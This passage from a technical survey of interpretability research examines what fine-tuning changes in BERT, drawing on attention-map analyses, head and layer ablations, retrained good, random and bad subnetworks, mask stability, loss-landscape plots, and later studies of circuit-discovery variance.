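On every task but QQP, the last two layers changed most. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that these layers encode the task-specific features behind the improvement in scores, while earlier layers supply more basic information. That would mean fine-tuning reuses existing features in the lower ten layers and possibly builds new ones in the top two. But a larger change does not necessarily mean that a layer matters more. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) points out that the layers nearest the output may change most simply because gradients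 shrink on their way down through the network.

### Five kinds of attention map

Kovaleva and colleagues also looked through the maps by eye and sorted them into five types.

| Pattern | Where the attention goes | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | From every position to the same few tokens, mainly CLS and SEP | Pretraining |
| Diagonal | To the previous or next token | Pretraining |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of the two | Pretraining |
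| Block | Within the same sentence, when the input has two | Possibly grammar or meaning |
| Heterogeneous | Varies with the input, with no fixed shape | Most likely to reflect linguistic features |

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained an eight-layer convolutional network to label the rest. The network's F1 score on the hand-labelled maps was 0.86. The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32 percent on MRPC to 61 percent on QQP. The researchers treat these shares as upper limits on the proportion of heads that could capture linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators.

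"Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT" measured attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negations to test the hypothesis that some of the vertical stripes in attention maps marked linguistically important words. Almost all the stripes were attention to CLS, mostly in the earlier layers, or to SEP, mostly in the later ones. Fine-tuning increased some heads' attention to nouns and direct objects on MRPC, RTE and QQP, and to negations on QNLI, but these weights were negligible compared with those on CLS and SEP.

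The same few attention patterns recurred in many heads on every task, which Kovaleva and colleagues took as a sign that BERT has more heads than it needs. The attention maps alone don't show this, because each head has its own value matrix $W_v$, so two heads that both attend to the previous word can extract different information from it.

### Starting from random weights

To find out how much pretraining contributes, they also trained BERT on each task from random weights. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for STS-B, where the figures are presumably correlations multiplied by 100. The last column repeats the scores for always choosing the most common answer.

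| Task | Random start | Pretrained start | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 68.3 | 82.3 | 68 |
| STS-B | 2.9 | 82.7 | 2 |
| SST-2 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 51 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 78.6 | 63 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 64.6 | 53 |
| QNLI | 49.5 | 84.4 | 51 |
| MNLI | 61.0 | 78.6 | 35 |

The model that started from random weights learned essentially nothing on five of the seven tasks. One of these was QQP, where it had a large training set but scored an F1 of zero, meaning it never correctly identified a pair of questions as equivalent. This looks more like a failure of training than proof that the labelled data contain too little information. All the models apparently had the usual three passes over the data, whereas Hao and colleagues gave their randomly initialized models 8 or 16.

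Only MNLI and SST-2 allow a meaningful comparison. The randomly initialized model closed about 60 percent of the gap between the score from always giving the most common answer and the pretrained model's score on MNLI, and about 72 percent on SST-2. A network can therefore learn a good deal from labelled examples alone, but pretraining still added 17.6 points on MNLI and 11.5 on SST-2, by providing ready-made mechanisms, an easier starting point for training, or both.

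The pretrained scores have problems too. Kovaleva and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached 78.6 percent on MNLI, while Merchant and colleagues averaged 83.3 percent over three runs of the same architecture. Using the higher figure, the gap between random and pretrained starts on MNLI would be about 22 points. A model that scores almost five points lower may have different attention maps from a well-tuned one, so the cosine comparison needed repeating on better models, which later studies have done.

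### Making attention uniform

Michel and colleagues deleted a head by setting its output to zero. Kovaleva and colleagues instead set all its attention weights to $1/n$, so that its contribution at every position became

$$W_o^h W_v^h \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

With uniform attention, a head still processes the input but no longer selects tokens. This tests whether the model needs the head's attention pattern, rather than whether it needs the head at all. It doesn't always disrupt the model less than deleting the head would. A head that puts nearly all its weight on SEP may normally contribute very little, and uniform attention makes it add an average of the whole input, which later layers were not trained to receive from that head.

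On every task, disabling some heads improved the score. The largest gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points, while disabling a layer on QNLI and MNLI lowered it by up to 0.2. The RTE validation set has only 277 examples, so the gain there amounts to about nine more correct answers. It is also the best result from 12 layers, and the layer was chosen on the same examples used to measure the gain. Choosing the best result can't explain all the gains, because disabling a random head also helped on average on MRPC and RTE. These two tasks have few training examples, and the heads may have overfitted to them.

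Kovaleva and colleagues then looked for heads in pretrained BERT with a recognisable linguistic role. They used FrameNet, a database that marks the roles words play in a situation, such as the buyer and the goods in a sale. In 473 short sentences, two of the 144 heads put unusually high weight on pairs of words that FrameNet links, averaging 0.201 and 0.209. Both averages exceed the 99th percentile for all heads, but the top two of 144 always do. The researchers call the evidence limited.

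Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any task, so fine-tuned BERT apparently doesn't rely on all the linguistic information that researchers can find in the pretrained model. But the experiment disabled only one head at a time. Since the two heads do similar work, the remaining one might have compensated for the loss of the other.

Another pair of heads better supports the reuse explanation. The models fine-tuned on STS-B and RTE both depended on head 1 in layer 4 and head 12 in layer 2. On a sample of inputs, both heads gave high weight to words that occur in both sentences. Comparing sentences word by word is a reasonable way to judge similarity or entailment, and two separately fine-tuned models used the same heads for it, well below the layers that changed most. Kovaleva and colleagues did not report whether these heads already matched words before fine-tuning. Evidence that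 they did would have made the case much stronger.

### The same attention with a different output

A toy example shows why unchanged attention doesn't imply an unchanged mechanism. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, A and B, and its value matrix turns each token into a single number. The head's output is the average of these numbers, weighted by attention.

| Case | Attention to A and B | Values of A and B | Output | Cosine with pretrained attention |
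|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| New value matrix | 0.8, 0.2 | −1, 1 | −0.6 | 1.00 |
| New attention | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.47 |

The pretrained head always outputs 1, because the attention weights add up to one and both values are 1. Its output therefore doesn't depend on which token it attends to. With the new value matrix, the output ranges from −1, when all the attention is on A, to 1, when it is all on B, so the head's function has changed even though its attention map is the same. In the last row, the map changes a great deal but the output doesn't change.

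Attention to SEP creates a separate problem for the cosine score. Suppose every token gives a share $s$ of its attention to SEP and the rest to one other token, and fine-tuning moves the whole of that rest to a different token. The cosine between the old and new maps is then

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

Suppose a head gives a share $s$ of its attention to SEP both before and after fine-tuning, and the rest moves from one ordinary word to another. The cosine similarity between the two attention distributions is then $s^2/(s^2 + (1-s)^2)$, which is 0.988 for $s = 0.9$ and 0.845 for $s = 0.7$. If SEP's value vector is close to zero, most of the head's output may have changed even when the similarity is close to 1. This could affect the many heads in BERT's later layers that attend mainly to SEP.

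### Effective attention

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated much of the analysis after removing the part of the attention map that can't affect the output. Let $A$ be a head's attention map and $V$ the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors, so that the head computes $AV$ (before $W_o$ is applied). If some combination $u$ of value vectors adds up to zero, so that $uV = 0$, then adding $u$ to any row of $A$ changes the map but not the output. Such combinations must exist when the input has more than 64 tokens, because each value vector has only 64 numbers. Sun and Marasović projected the rows of $A$ onto the space of these combinations and subtracted the result:

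$$A^{\perp} = A - P(A), \qquad A^{\perp} V = AV$$

The remainder $A^{\perp}$ is called effective attention. Its entries can be negative, so they are no longer shares. In the toy example, the first and third rows both reduce to effective weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the second to 0.3 and −0.3. Effective attention correctly groups the two cases with the same output. But it is incomplete, because reversing the sign of every value vector would reverse the head's output and leave effective attention unchanged.

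With effective attention, far fewer maps had vertical stripes. On STS-B, the vertical share fell from 35.5 to 13.6 percent and the block share rose from 4.0 to 36.0. MRPC showed a similar shift, while SST-2, whose inputs are single sentences, changed little. These percentages are rough, since they come from Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier, which had learned from ordinary maps without negative entries. (Four of the five ordinary-attention percentages are also identical for RTE and QNLI, which suggests a copying error.)

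Sun and Marasović then looked at the last layer's attention from the CLS token, whose vector goes to the classifier. On four of the five tasks, SEP lost its prominence, and weight shifted towards nouns, verbs and pronouns. Attention to CLS stayed about the same. They also cite Kobayashi and colleagues, who measured the length of the vector each token contributes instead of its attention weight and found that SEP and punctuation contribute little.

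When they repeated the comparison before and after fine-tuning, the last two layers again changed the most, so attention to SEP doesn't explain where Kovaleva and colleagues found the largest changes. It may still have hidden smaller changes in lower layers.

### Changes in the vectors themselves

Comparing each layer's output vectors avoids some of these problems because those vectors also reflect changes to the value matrices and MLP blocks. Merchant and colleagues selected 5,000 tokens, computed the similarity of every pair in pretrained BERT-base and in a fine-tuned copy, and correlated the two sets of similarities. This method, called representational similarity analysis, measures how well the tokens keep their positions relative to one another. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the lower layers had barely changed on Wikipedia sentences, and the correlation at the second-to-last layer was still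 0.84. The vectors changed more on MLNI's own sentence pairs, so a comparison on general text understates how much fine-tuning changes the vectors for the task's inputs.

In the same study, Merchant and colleagues tested more directly which changes the task requires by freezing BERT's lower layers at their pretrained values and fine-tuning only the layers above. Accuracy on MNLI didn't fall significantly until they froze the last two layers. Pretraining can therefore supply everything the lower ten layers contribute, which is much stronger evidence for reuse than similar attention maps. However, the top two layers have about 14 million weights, enough to learn something new from the lower layers' output.

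Results differed between tasks. For questions about a passage of text, performance dropped when three or fewer layers could change. A model fine-tuned to parse sentences changed from layer 4 or 5 upwards, which is surprising because earlier work had found much syntactic information in pretrained BERT. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a tree structure takes more layers. Training time may also have contributed, since they trained the parser for 20 passes over its data, much longer than the MNLI schedule they took from Devlin and colleagues.

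To test whether fine-tuning erases linguistic information from BERT, they also trained small classifiers to predict properties such as parts of speech and coreference from its frozen vectors. After fine-tuning on MNLI, scores on eight of these tests fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points. A BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the pretrained one. Most of the linguistic information therefore survives fine-tuning, though the MNLI classifier may not use it.

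In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied how fine-tuning moves the vectors of examples with different labels. They grouped these vectors into non-overlapping clusters, each containing a single label. If a task needs only one cluster per label, a linear classifier can solve it. BERT-base met this condition before fine-tuning on four tasks, including tagging parts of speech and labelling the grammatical relation between two words. Fine-tuning pushed the clusters further apart but largely preserved their relative positions.

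This roughly matches the reuse explanation, which predicts that the distinctions already exist and fine-tuning makes them easier to use. But these four tasks concern words and pairs of words, not whole sentences, and training examples are easier to separate in 768 dimensions than in a few. On the fifth task, sorting questions into 50 types, the labels were not linearly separable in BERT-base before or after fine-tuning. The number of clusters still fell from 162 to 51, and a separately trained classifier improved from 85.2 to 90.4 percent.

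Attention can also remain stable while representations diverge. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, compared 25 BERT models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. Since each model may arrange the same information differently, they first trained an invertible network to translate one model's vectors into another's, then measured the remaining distance. Before fine-tuning, this distance was about 0.02 in the lower six layers and rose to just over 0.06 at the top. Fine-tuning left the lower layers about as similar as before but doubled the largest distance to 0.12. The distance between the models' attention weights stayed around 0.0002 to 0.0004 throughout.

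Attention weights and vectors are on different scales, so the much smaller figures for attention don't show that it is more stable. It is more informative that one distance doubled during fine-tuning while the other hardly moved. Because these distances compare models with each other, all 25 could have changed their attention in the same way. Even so, the results are a reason to be wary of using attention maps to judge whether two fine-tuned models work alike. The divergence fits the idea that fine-tuning can produce different solutions in different runs, but Ren and colleagues also found that the translated vectors still carried much of the task information. When they fed one model's translated final vectors to another model's classifier, accuracy on MNLI averaged about 76 percent.

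### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *DeformAr*, Younes (2025) repeated the cosine comparison with English BERT and AraBERT, a similar Arabic model, both fine-tuned to find names of people, places and organisations. The lower layers again changed little. In the top three layers, many heads in the English model scored below 0.8, but fewer did in the Arabic model. The two models differ in their pretraining and fine-tuning data as well as in language, so the reason for this difference is unclear.

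Younes also compared the weights that produce the attention. Each head's query, key and value matrices remained very similar after fine-tuning in both languages, even where the attention maps had changed considerably. This is probably because small changes accumulate, since each layer receives vectors that the layers below have already altered. The comparison joins the three matrices into one vector, so a change confined to the value matrix could go unnoticed. As with Budhraja and colleagues' weight measurements, a small change may still be important.

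*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) examines a much larger model, RankLLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters in 32 layers and scores how relevant a document is to a search query. Its developers fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Perlman and colleagues measured how much attention goes to particular kinds of token pairs, excluding the first token of the input, which absorbs attention much as SEP does in BERT. Fine-tuning increased attention from the document to the query in layers 8 to 22. It also increased attention to rare words in layers 8 to 19, but reduced it in the layers above.

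They then removed the fine-tuning from the attention matrices of some layers while keeping it in all the MLP blocks. This measures the value of the changes to a layer's attention, whereas disabling heads measures the value of the heads themselves. Keeping the attention changes only in layers 10 to 18 was enough to recover more than half of the improvement in ranking quality, and removing them from those layers did more harm than removing them elsewhere. In a second version of the model, for longer documents, the critical layers were roughly 7 to 16.

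The changes that improved performance most were in the middle of the network, whereas BERT's attention maps changed most in the last two layers. The studies differ in model, task, training method and measure, so this contrast may have several causes. But Perlman and colleagues tested where the changes improved performance, while Kovaleva and colleagues only measured their size.

The evidence linking the new attention patterns to better rankings is weaker. Across groups of six neighbouring layers, the increase in attention from document to query had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the benefit of keeping that group's fine-tuning. The groups overlap, so they are not independent observations, and Perlman and colleagues stress that a correlation doesn't establish a causal mechanism. Fine-tuning could also have increased attention either by strengthening heads that already connected the two texts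 (reuse) or by giving that role to heads that had done something else (construction).

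## Retraining the best, random and worst sets of heads and MLP blocks

Prasanna and colleagues used retraining to test whether a given set of heads and MLP blocks in pretrained BERT contains something that a task can use, which neither deletion nor attention maps show. They pruned fine-tuned BERT-base, reset the remaining heads and blocks to their pretrained weights, and fine-tuned them again. They did the same with a randomly chosen set and with the set that pruning had removed. Even the removed set could learn several tasks fairly well, but on others the choice of heads and blocks mattered a great deal.

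### Finding the subnetworks

The experiments covered all nine GLUE tasks, with five random seeds for the new classifier on each. For structured pruning, Prasanna and colleagues scored heads with the importance score of Michel and colleagues, and gave each MLP block a mask variable so they could score blocks the same way. In each round they removed the lowest-scoring 10 percent of heads and the lowest-scoring MLP block. They stopped before performance fell below 90 percent of the full model's, then tried removing more heads alone, and finally more MLP blocks alone.

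On average, 49 percent of the heads and 75 percent of the MLP blocks survived pruning, or about 71 heads and 9 blocks. When the researchers pruned only heads, they could keep as few as 22 percent of them, and when they pruned only MLP blocks, as few as 50 percent. So more heads can be removed from BERT if all its MLP blocks are intact. The earlier deletion experiments left every MLP block in place, and the number of heads they found dispensable depends on that condition.

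Prasanna and colleagues called the elements that survived pruning the "good" subnetwork and compared it with two others of the same size. The "random" subnetwork was sampled at random from the whole model, and the "bad" one contained the pruned elements plus enough randomly chosen survivors to reach the same size. They reset each subnetwork's weights, except the embeddings, to their pretrained values and fine-tuned it, initializing the classifier with the same seed they had used to find the mask.

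The 90 percent threshold is lenient, since a winning ticket has to match the full network, and it is much more lenient on some tasks than on others. On MNLI, a subnetwork at the threshold scores 0.76 and keeps 83 percent of the full model's lead over always giving the same answer. On RTE, it scores 0.57 and keeps only 37 percent. WNLI is useless here because the full model scored 0.34, below the 0.56 from always giving the same answer, and structured pruning removed the entire network.

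Prasanna and colleagues used the same development examples to compute the importance scores, decide when to stop pruning, and run the final test. They did this deliberately, to find the best and worst parts of BERT for one specific sample, and did not expect the subnetworks to generalise to other data. The choice inflates the results of the good subnetworks but biases the test against the bad ones, which contain whatever was least useful for those examples. Selection on the test data therefore can't explain why a bad subnetwork does well.

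### Results after retraining

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs. The last column is for BERT with random instead of pretrained weights, randomly pruned to the size of the bad subnetwork.

| Task | Full model | Good | Random | Bad | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.08 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.63 |
| QQP | 0.91 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.11 | 0.78 |
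| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.12 | 0.59 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 0.78 |
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.23 | 0.41 ± 0.11 | 0.00 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.75 ± 0.23 | 0.79 ± 0.08 | 0.61 ± 0.21 | 0.14 |
| MRPC | 0.84 | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.67 |
| RTE | 0.63 | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.59 ± 0.04 | 0.53 |

On MNLI, the good subnetwork scored 0.76, the random one 0.64 and the bad one 0.60 before retraining, but the choice of heads and MLP blocks made no difference afterward. Over the eight tasks in the table, the retrained subnetworks average 0.76 (good), 0.73 (random) and 0.69 (bad), against 0.82 for the full model. None of the three types matches full BERT, so the title's claim that "all tickets are winning" is loose. Rogers is more careful in an essay on the work of Prasanna and colleagues, saying that with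 structured pruning, BERT has no losing tickets, even if it doesn't fully win.

Some of the standard deviations are so large that they probably come from failed runs. The random subnetworks' CoLA result, 0.42 ± 0.23, would fit four runs at about 0.53 and one at zero. Their MRPC result, 0.68 ± 0.21, would fit four runs at 0.77 and one that always predicted the rarer class, which scores 0.32. If so, most random subnetworks did as well as the good ones on these tasks too, despite their lower averages.

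Prasanna and colleagues blame such runs on a poor match between the remaining network and the classifier's random start. This would favour the good subnetworks, because pruning selected each of them to work with one particular start. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) explains failed runs of the full model differently. In those runs, on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, the gradients vanished and training settled in a region with a high training error. On this view, a low score may result from training getting stuck, and is weak evidence of what the subnetwork contains.

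Training for longer did not help the bad subnetworks. Their average score over all nine tasks was 0.682 after three passes over the data and 0.679 after six.

The bad subnetworks still contain useful pretrained weights, since they outperformed a randomly initialised BERT. They averaged 0.67 over all nine tasks, compared with 0.52 for the random BERT and 0.66 for an older recurrent network with pretrained word vectors. But more than 60 percent of the gap between the bad subnetworks and the random BERT comes from CoLA and STS-B. On QQP, MRPC and RTE, the bad subnetworks scored at most five points higher than the random BERT.

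### Why "bad" is not the opposite of "good"

If more than half of the elements survive pruning, the removed ones are too few to fill a subnetwork of the same size. Suppose that a share $s$ of all elements survives, with $s > 1/2$. The bad subnetwork then takes the removed share, $1 - s$, and needs another $s - (1 - s) = 2s - 1$ from the survivors. The fraction of the bad subnetwork that also belongs to the good one is

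$$\frac{2s - 1}{s}$$

Components that survived pruning make up a third ($0.2/0.6$) of the bad subnetwork at $s = 0.6$ and two-thirds at $s = 0.75$. A random subnetwork shares a fraction $s$ of its components with the good one on average, which is 60 percent at $s = 0.6$.

The overlap is much greater for MLP blocks than for heads. On the average figures above, pruning removes 73 heads and keeps 71, so a bad subnetwork need not include any of the surviving heads. But pruning removes only 3 of the 12 MLP blocks. If the researchers matched the number of blocks, a bad subnetwork had to include 6 of the 9 good ones. Because MLP blocks are much larger than heads, these six hold about half of the bad subnetwork's weights, not counting embeddings.

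The equal scores on MNLI therefore show only that BERT can learn the task with a completely different set of heads, much as Budhraja and colleagues found with random sets, not that it can do so with a completely different set of MLP blocks.

### Much smaller subnetworks

A further experiment in the appendix avoids this overlap by using three subnetworks with no elements in common. The good subnetwork now contained only the heads and MLP blocks that had survived in all five runs on a task, which Prasanna and colleagues call "super-survivors". For most tasks these made up about 10 to 26 percent of the model's weights. The bad subnetwork consisted of the elements least likely to survive, and the random one consisted of elements from neither group. The researchers again reset the subnetworks to pretrained weights and fine-tuned them.

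| Task | Good | Random | Bad | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| QQP | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| QNLI | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| CoLA | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| STS-B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| MRPC | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| RTE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Prasanna and colleagues stress that on six of the nine tasks, the bad and random subnetworks did nearly as well as the good one. They infer that unique linguistic information is not why the super-survivors survived. But three of those six tasks must be MRPC, RTE and WNLI, where the subnetworks tied because none of them did noticeably better than always giving the same answer.

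The best, random and worst subnetworks really do tie on MNLI, QQP and SST-2. On MNLI, three small subnetworks with no heads or MLP blocks in common all reached about 0.76. Before retraining, all three had scored no better than a constant answer, so the improvement came during the second round of fine-tuning. The pretrained weights still helped. The much larger network with random weights reached only 0.63, so even the least useful tenth or quarter of pretrained BERT gave a considerable advantage. Whatever pretrained BERT provides for MNLI must be available in many parts of the network.

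CoLA and STS-B give the opposite result. The super-survivors kept most of the full model's score (0.49 of 0.56 on CoLA and 0.80 of 0.89 on STS-B), while the other subnetworks learned almost nothing. On STS-B, the bad subnetwork did no better than random weights. Selection on the development set can hardly explain the 67-point gap on STS-B, because a mask with 156 entries can store little information about 1,500 examples and the weights were trained afresh on other data.

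This is the best evidence for reuse in the study, especially as both tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples. However, the amount of training is a confound, because three passes over STS-B cover about 17,000 examples, while three passes over MNLI cover nearly 1.2 million. The bad subnetworks might have caught up on STS-B with many more passes, but the test of longer training covered only the larger subnetworks and stopped at six passes. Dataset size also doesn't explain everything, because QNLI has more examples than SST-2 but performance on it depends much more on which parts remain.

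### Removing single weights instead

Prasanna and colleagues also pruned individual weights. They repeatedly removed the 10 percent of weights closest to zero from the fine-tuned model, excluding the embeddings, for as long as performance stayed above the same 90 percent threshold. (Chen and colleagues also pruned iteratively, but trained the model further between cuts.) Each head and MLP block lost about half of its weights. On seven of the nine tasks, weight pruning removed 10 to 15 percent more weights than structured pruning did. The table shows scores after retraining.

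| Task | Full model | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

When retrained, the good subnetworks nearly match the full model, but the bad ones are clearly losing tickets. They average 0.51 over the nine tasks, slightly below the 0.52 of the structured subnetwork with random weights.

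Overlap explains only part of the contrast with structured pruning. When about half of the weights survive, the bad subnetwork contains hardly any of the surviving weights. But the small bad subnetwork of whole heads and MLP blocks shared nothing with the good one, and it still scored 0.77 on MNLI with far fewer weights.

A likelier reason is that the two methods damage the pretrained weights differently. Structured pruning leaves each remaining matrix unchanged from pretraining, while magnitude pruning removes individual weights from within the matrices. If a matrix's weights followed a normal distribution around zero, the half with the larger magnitudes would hold 93 percent of the sum of squares and the other half 7 percent. The good subnetwork's matrices would then be close copies of the pretrained ones, while the bad subnetwork's would retain so little of them that every head and block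 would be broken. The bad subnetwork's failure therefore doesn't show that the small weights belong to parts of BERT without useful mechanisms.

### Different runs keep different heads

If a task depended on specific mechanisms in specific heads, pruning should keep the same heads whenever the experiment is repeated. Prasanna and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

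where $P$ is the average share of heads on which two runs agree (both keep the head or both remove it) and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical masks. Across the tasks it ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. If half of the heads survive, $P_e$ is 0.5, and two runs agree on about 58 to 66 percent of the heads instead of 50.

The masks vary across runs but are not random. According to Rogers's essay, the standard deviation of survival across the five runs was between 0.45 and 0.55 for about 70 percent of heads, which means that these heads survived in some runs and not in others. The other 30 percent, or about 43 heads, either survived every run or were pruned in every run. If each run kept a random half of the heads, only about 9 would be this consistent.

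The researchers also applied Cochran's Q test and found no significant similarity between the five masks. Kappa is the better guide because Cochran's Q compares how many heads survive in each run, not which ones.

The masks may vary because most heads on CoLA had similarly low importance scores in the first round, so small differences between runs could decide which ones were pruned. Rogers sees two possible interpretations. Most components may be redundant, so that nearly any selection contains the same information. Or the components may differ in what they contain, but the importance score is too insensitive to detect it. The small subnetworks on CoLA and STS-B support the second interpretation for those tasks, because the heads and blocks that survived every time were much more useful than the rest.

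Related tasks did not share more heads than less related ones. The Quora paraphrase task (QQP) had between 52 and 55 surviving heads in common with each of the news paraphrase task (MRPC) and the entailment task (MNLI). Tasks shared more heads than expected by chance, possibly because many tasks use the same mechanisms or because some heads keep the network trainable.

With single-weight pruning, the surviving share of each head or block varied by only about one percentage point between seeds, and Rogers describes these subnetworks as stable. Similar shares don't prove that the same weights survived, but most of them probably did, because a weight's size after fine-tuning depends mainly on its size after pretraining.

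Prasanna and colleagues asked whether the super-survivor heads were the ones most likely to handle language. They sorted attention maps into the five types that Kovaleva and colleagues had defined and treated the heterogeneous type as an upper limit on linguistic content. The correlation between being a super-survivor and having a heterogeneous map was 0.015, or 0.025 when they weighted attention by the length of the vector that each token contributes.

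This is evidence against the idea that the most reliable heads are those with complex attention patterns, but it is weaker evidence against linguistic mechanisms in general. For most tasks, 30 to 40 percent of the super-survivors' maps were diagonal, meaning attention to the previous or next word, and word order is part of language. Voita and colleagues had also found heads of this kind among the last to be pruned from a translation model. Prasanna and colleagues note that linguistic information may lie in combinations of heads and blocks, which classifying single heads would not reveal.

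### Does the loss landscape explain it?

Prasanna and colleagues tentatively suggest that BERT's success may have more to do with the shape of the optimisation surface than with specific pieces of linguistic knowledge. This is the starting-point explanation, and they cite the plots by Hao and colleagues as evidence for it. They also draw on their own results, in which bad subnetworks were trainable, masks were unstable and they found no link to attention patterns.

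Those plots treat all the weights of BERT-large as one point in a space with a dimension for each weight. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before training, $\theta_1$ the weights after training on the task, and $\theta_2$ the weights after training on some other dataset. The two directions $\delta_1 = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ and $\delta_2 = \theta_2 - \theta_0$ define a plane, once $\delta_2$ has been rescaled to the length of $\delta_1$. The plot shows the training loss at each point of this plane:

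$$f(\alpha, \beta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \alpha \delta_1 + \beta \delta_2)$$

Training starts at $(0, 0)$ and ends at $(1, 0)$. Hao and colleagues varied both coordinates from −4 to 4 and kept the classifier fixed at its trained values.

From the pretrained weights, the loss tended to fall steadily along the straight line to the end point. From random weights, the line was rougher, training moved in directions unlike the final one during the first few passes over the data, and on MRPC the path crossed an obstacle in the loss surface. When training on MRPC started from the pretrained weights, twenty more passes after the first five changed the weights little and left accuracy about the same. The development-set error formed similar wide valleys. Hao and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models generalise well because the error surface for new data is a slightly shifted version of the training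 surface, and a small shift does little harm in a wide valley.

The plots are good evidence that pretrained weights are easier to train, but weaker evidence that they lead to wider minima. The plots show only two of some 345 million directions, and one unit on the axes is the distance the weights moved in training, which may differ between the two starting points. A shorter unit makes the same minimum look wider. However, when Hao and colleagues normalised the axes in a one-dimensional version, the minimum after fine-tuning still looked flatter.

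The evidence that flat valleys lead to good generalisation is weaker. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested this link on 50 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI with different seeds. The correlation between sharpness (how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly) and test error never exceeded 0.04, even on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. Error on one part of HANS ranged from 45 to 95 percent. The experiment shows that flatness doesn't explain why some fine-tuned BERTs generalise better than others. It can't show whether flatness explains the advantage of pretrained weights over random ones, because all 50 models started from the same pretrained weights.

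Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, question the contrast between landscape and mechanism. They took pairs of models fine-tuned on the same task (MNLI, QQP or CoLA) and measured the loss along the straight line between their weights. The loss stayed low for some pairs but rose to a high barrier in the middle for others. The models fell into clusters, with low loss between members of a cluster and barriers between clusters. Different clusters generalised differently on test sets built to expose shortcuts, so where a model ends up in the landscape is connected to what it has learned to do.

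So "optimisation rather than linguistic knowledge" may be a false choice. At least for the larger datasets, the retraining results count against the idea that each task reuses a few irreplaceable heads. But they are compatible with the reuse of mechanisms that exist in many copies, and they don't show that the useful content of the pretrained weights is non-linguistic. Prasanna and colleagues also consider that GLUE may be easy enough for any large network to learn. This is hard to accept for CoLA and STS-B, where their scores for random weights were 0.00 and 0.14.

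### Is the instability real?

Work from 2025 and 2026 on larger language models helps us judge how much the unstable masks mean. Much of it concerns circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for most of a model's behaviour on a narrow task.

Some instability comes from the measurement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 without retraining the models, resampling the example sentences 100 times per task. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the connections they share divided by all the connections found in at least one of them, averaged 0.561. Changing the search settings could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to below 0.1. Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, made little difference to stability. The paper tentatively proposes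 an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

On the same scale, masks that keep half of BERT's heads with the kappas above would overlap by about 0.40 to 0.49, and chance alone would give 0.33. Circuits contain a much smaller share of a model's connections, so their chance overlap is far lower and 0.561 is more impressive than it seems. But if the search can produce such different results for one fixed model, different masks from five fine-tuning runs don't prove that the five models work differently. Prasanna and colleagues used the same development examples every time, so resampling didn't cause their masks to differ, but nearly tied importance scores are enough to have a similar effect.

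Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate measurement error from real variation. Scoring connections more accurately made circuits as stable or more stable under resampling, but it did not remove the differences between sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost nothing with circuits from the other. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap, 0.799, when they paraphrased their prompts, but they did not paraphrase the subject–verb task. If BERT also handles different kinds of sentence with different components, a single mask for all of MNLI averages over many mechanisms and could be unstable even if each mechanism were fixed.

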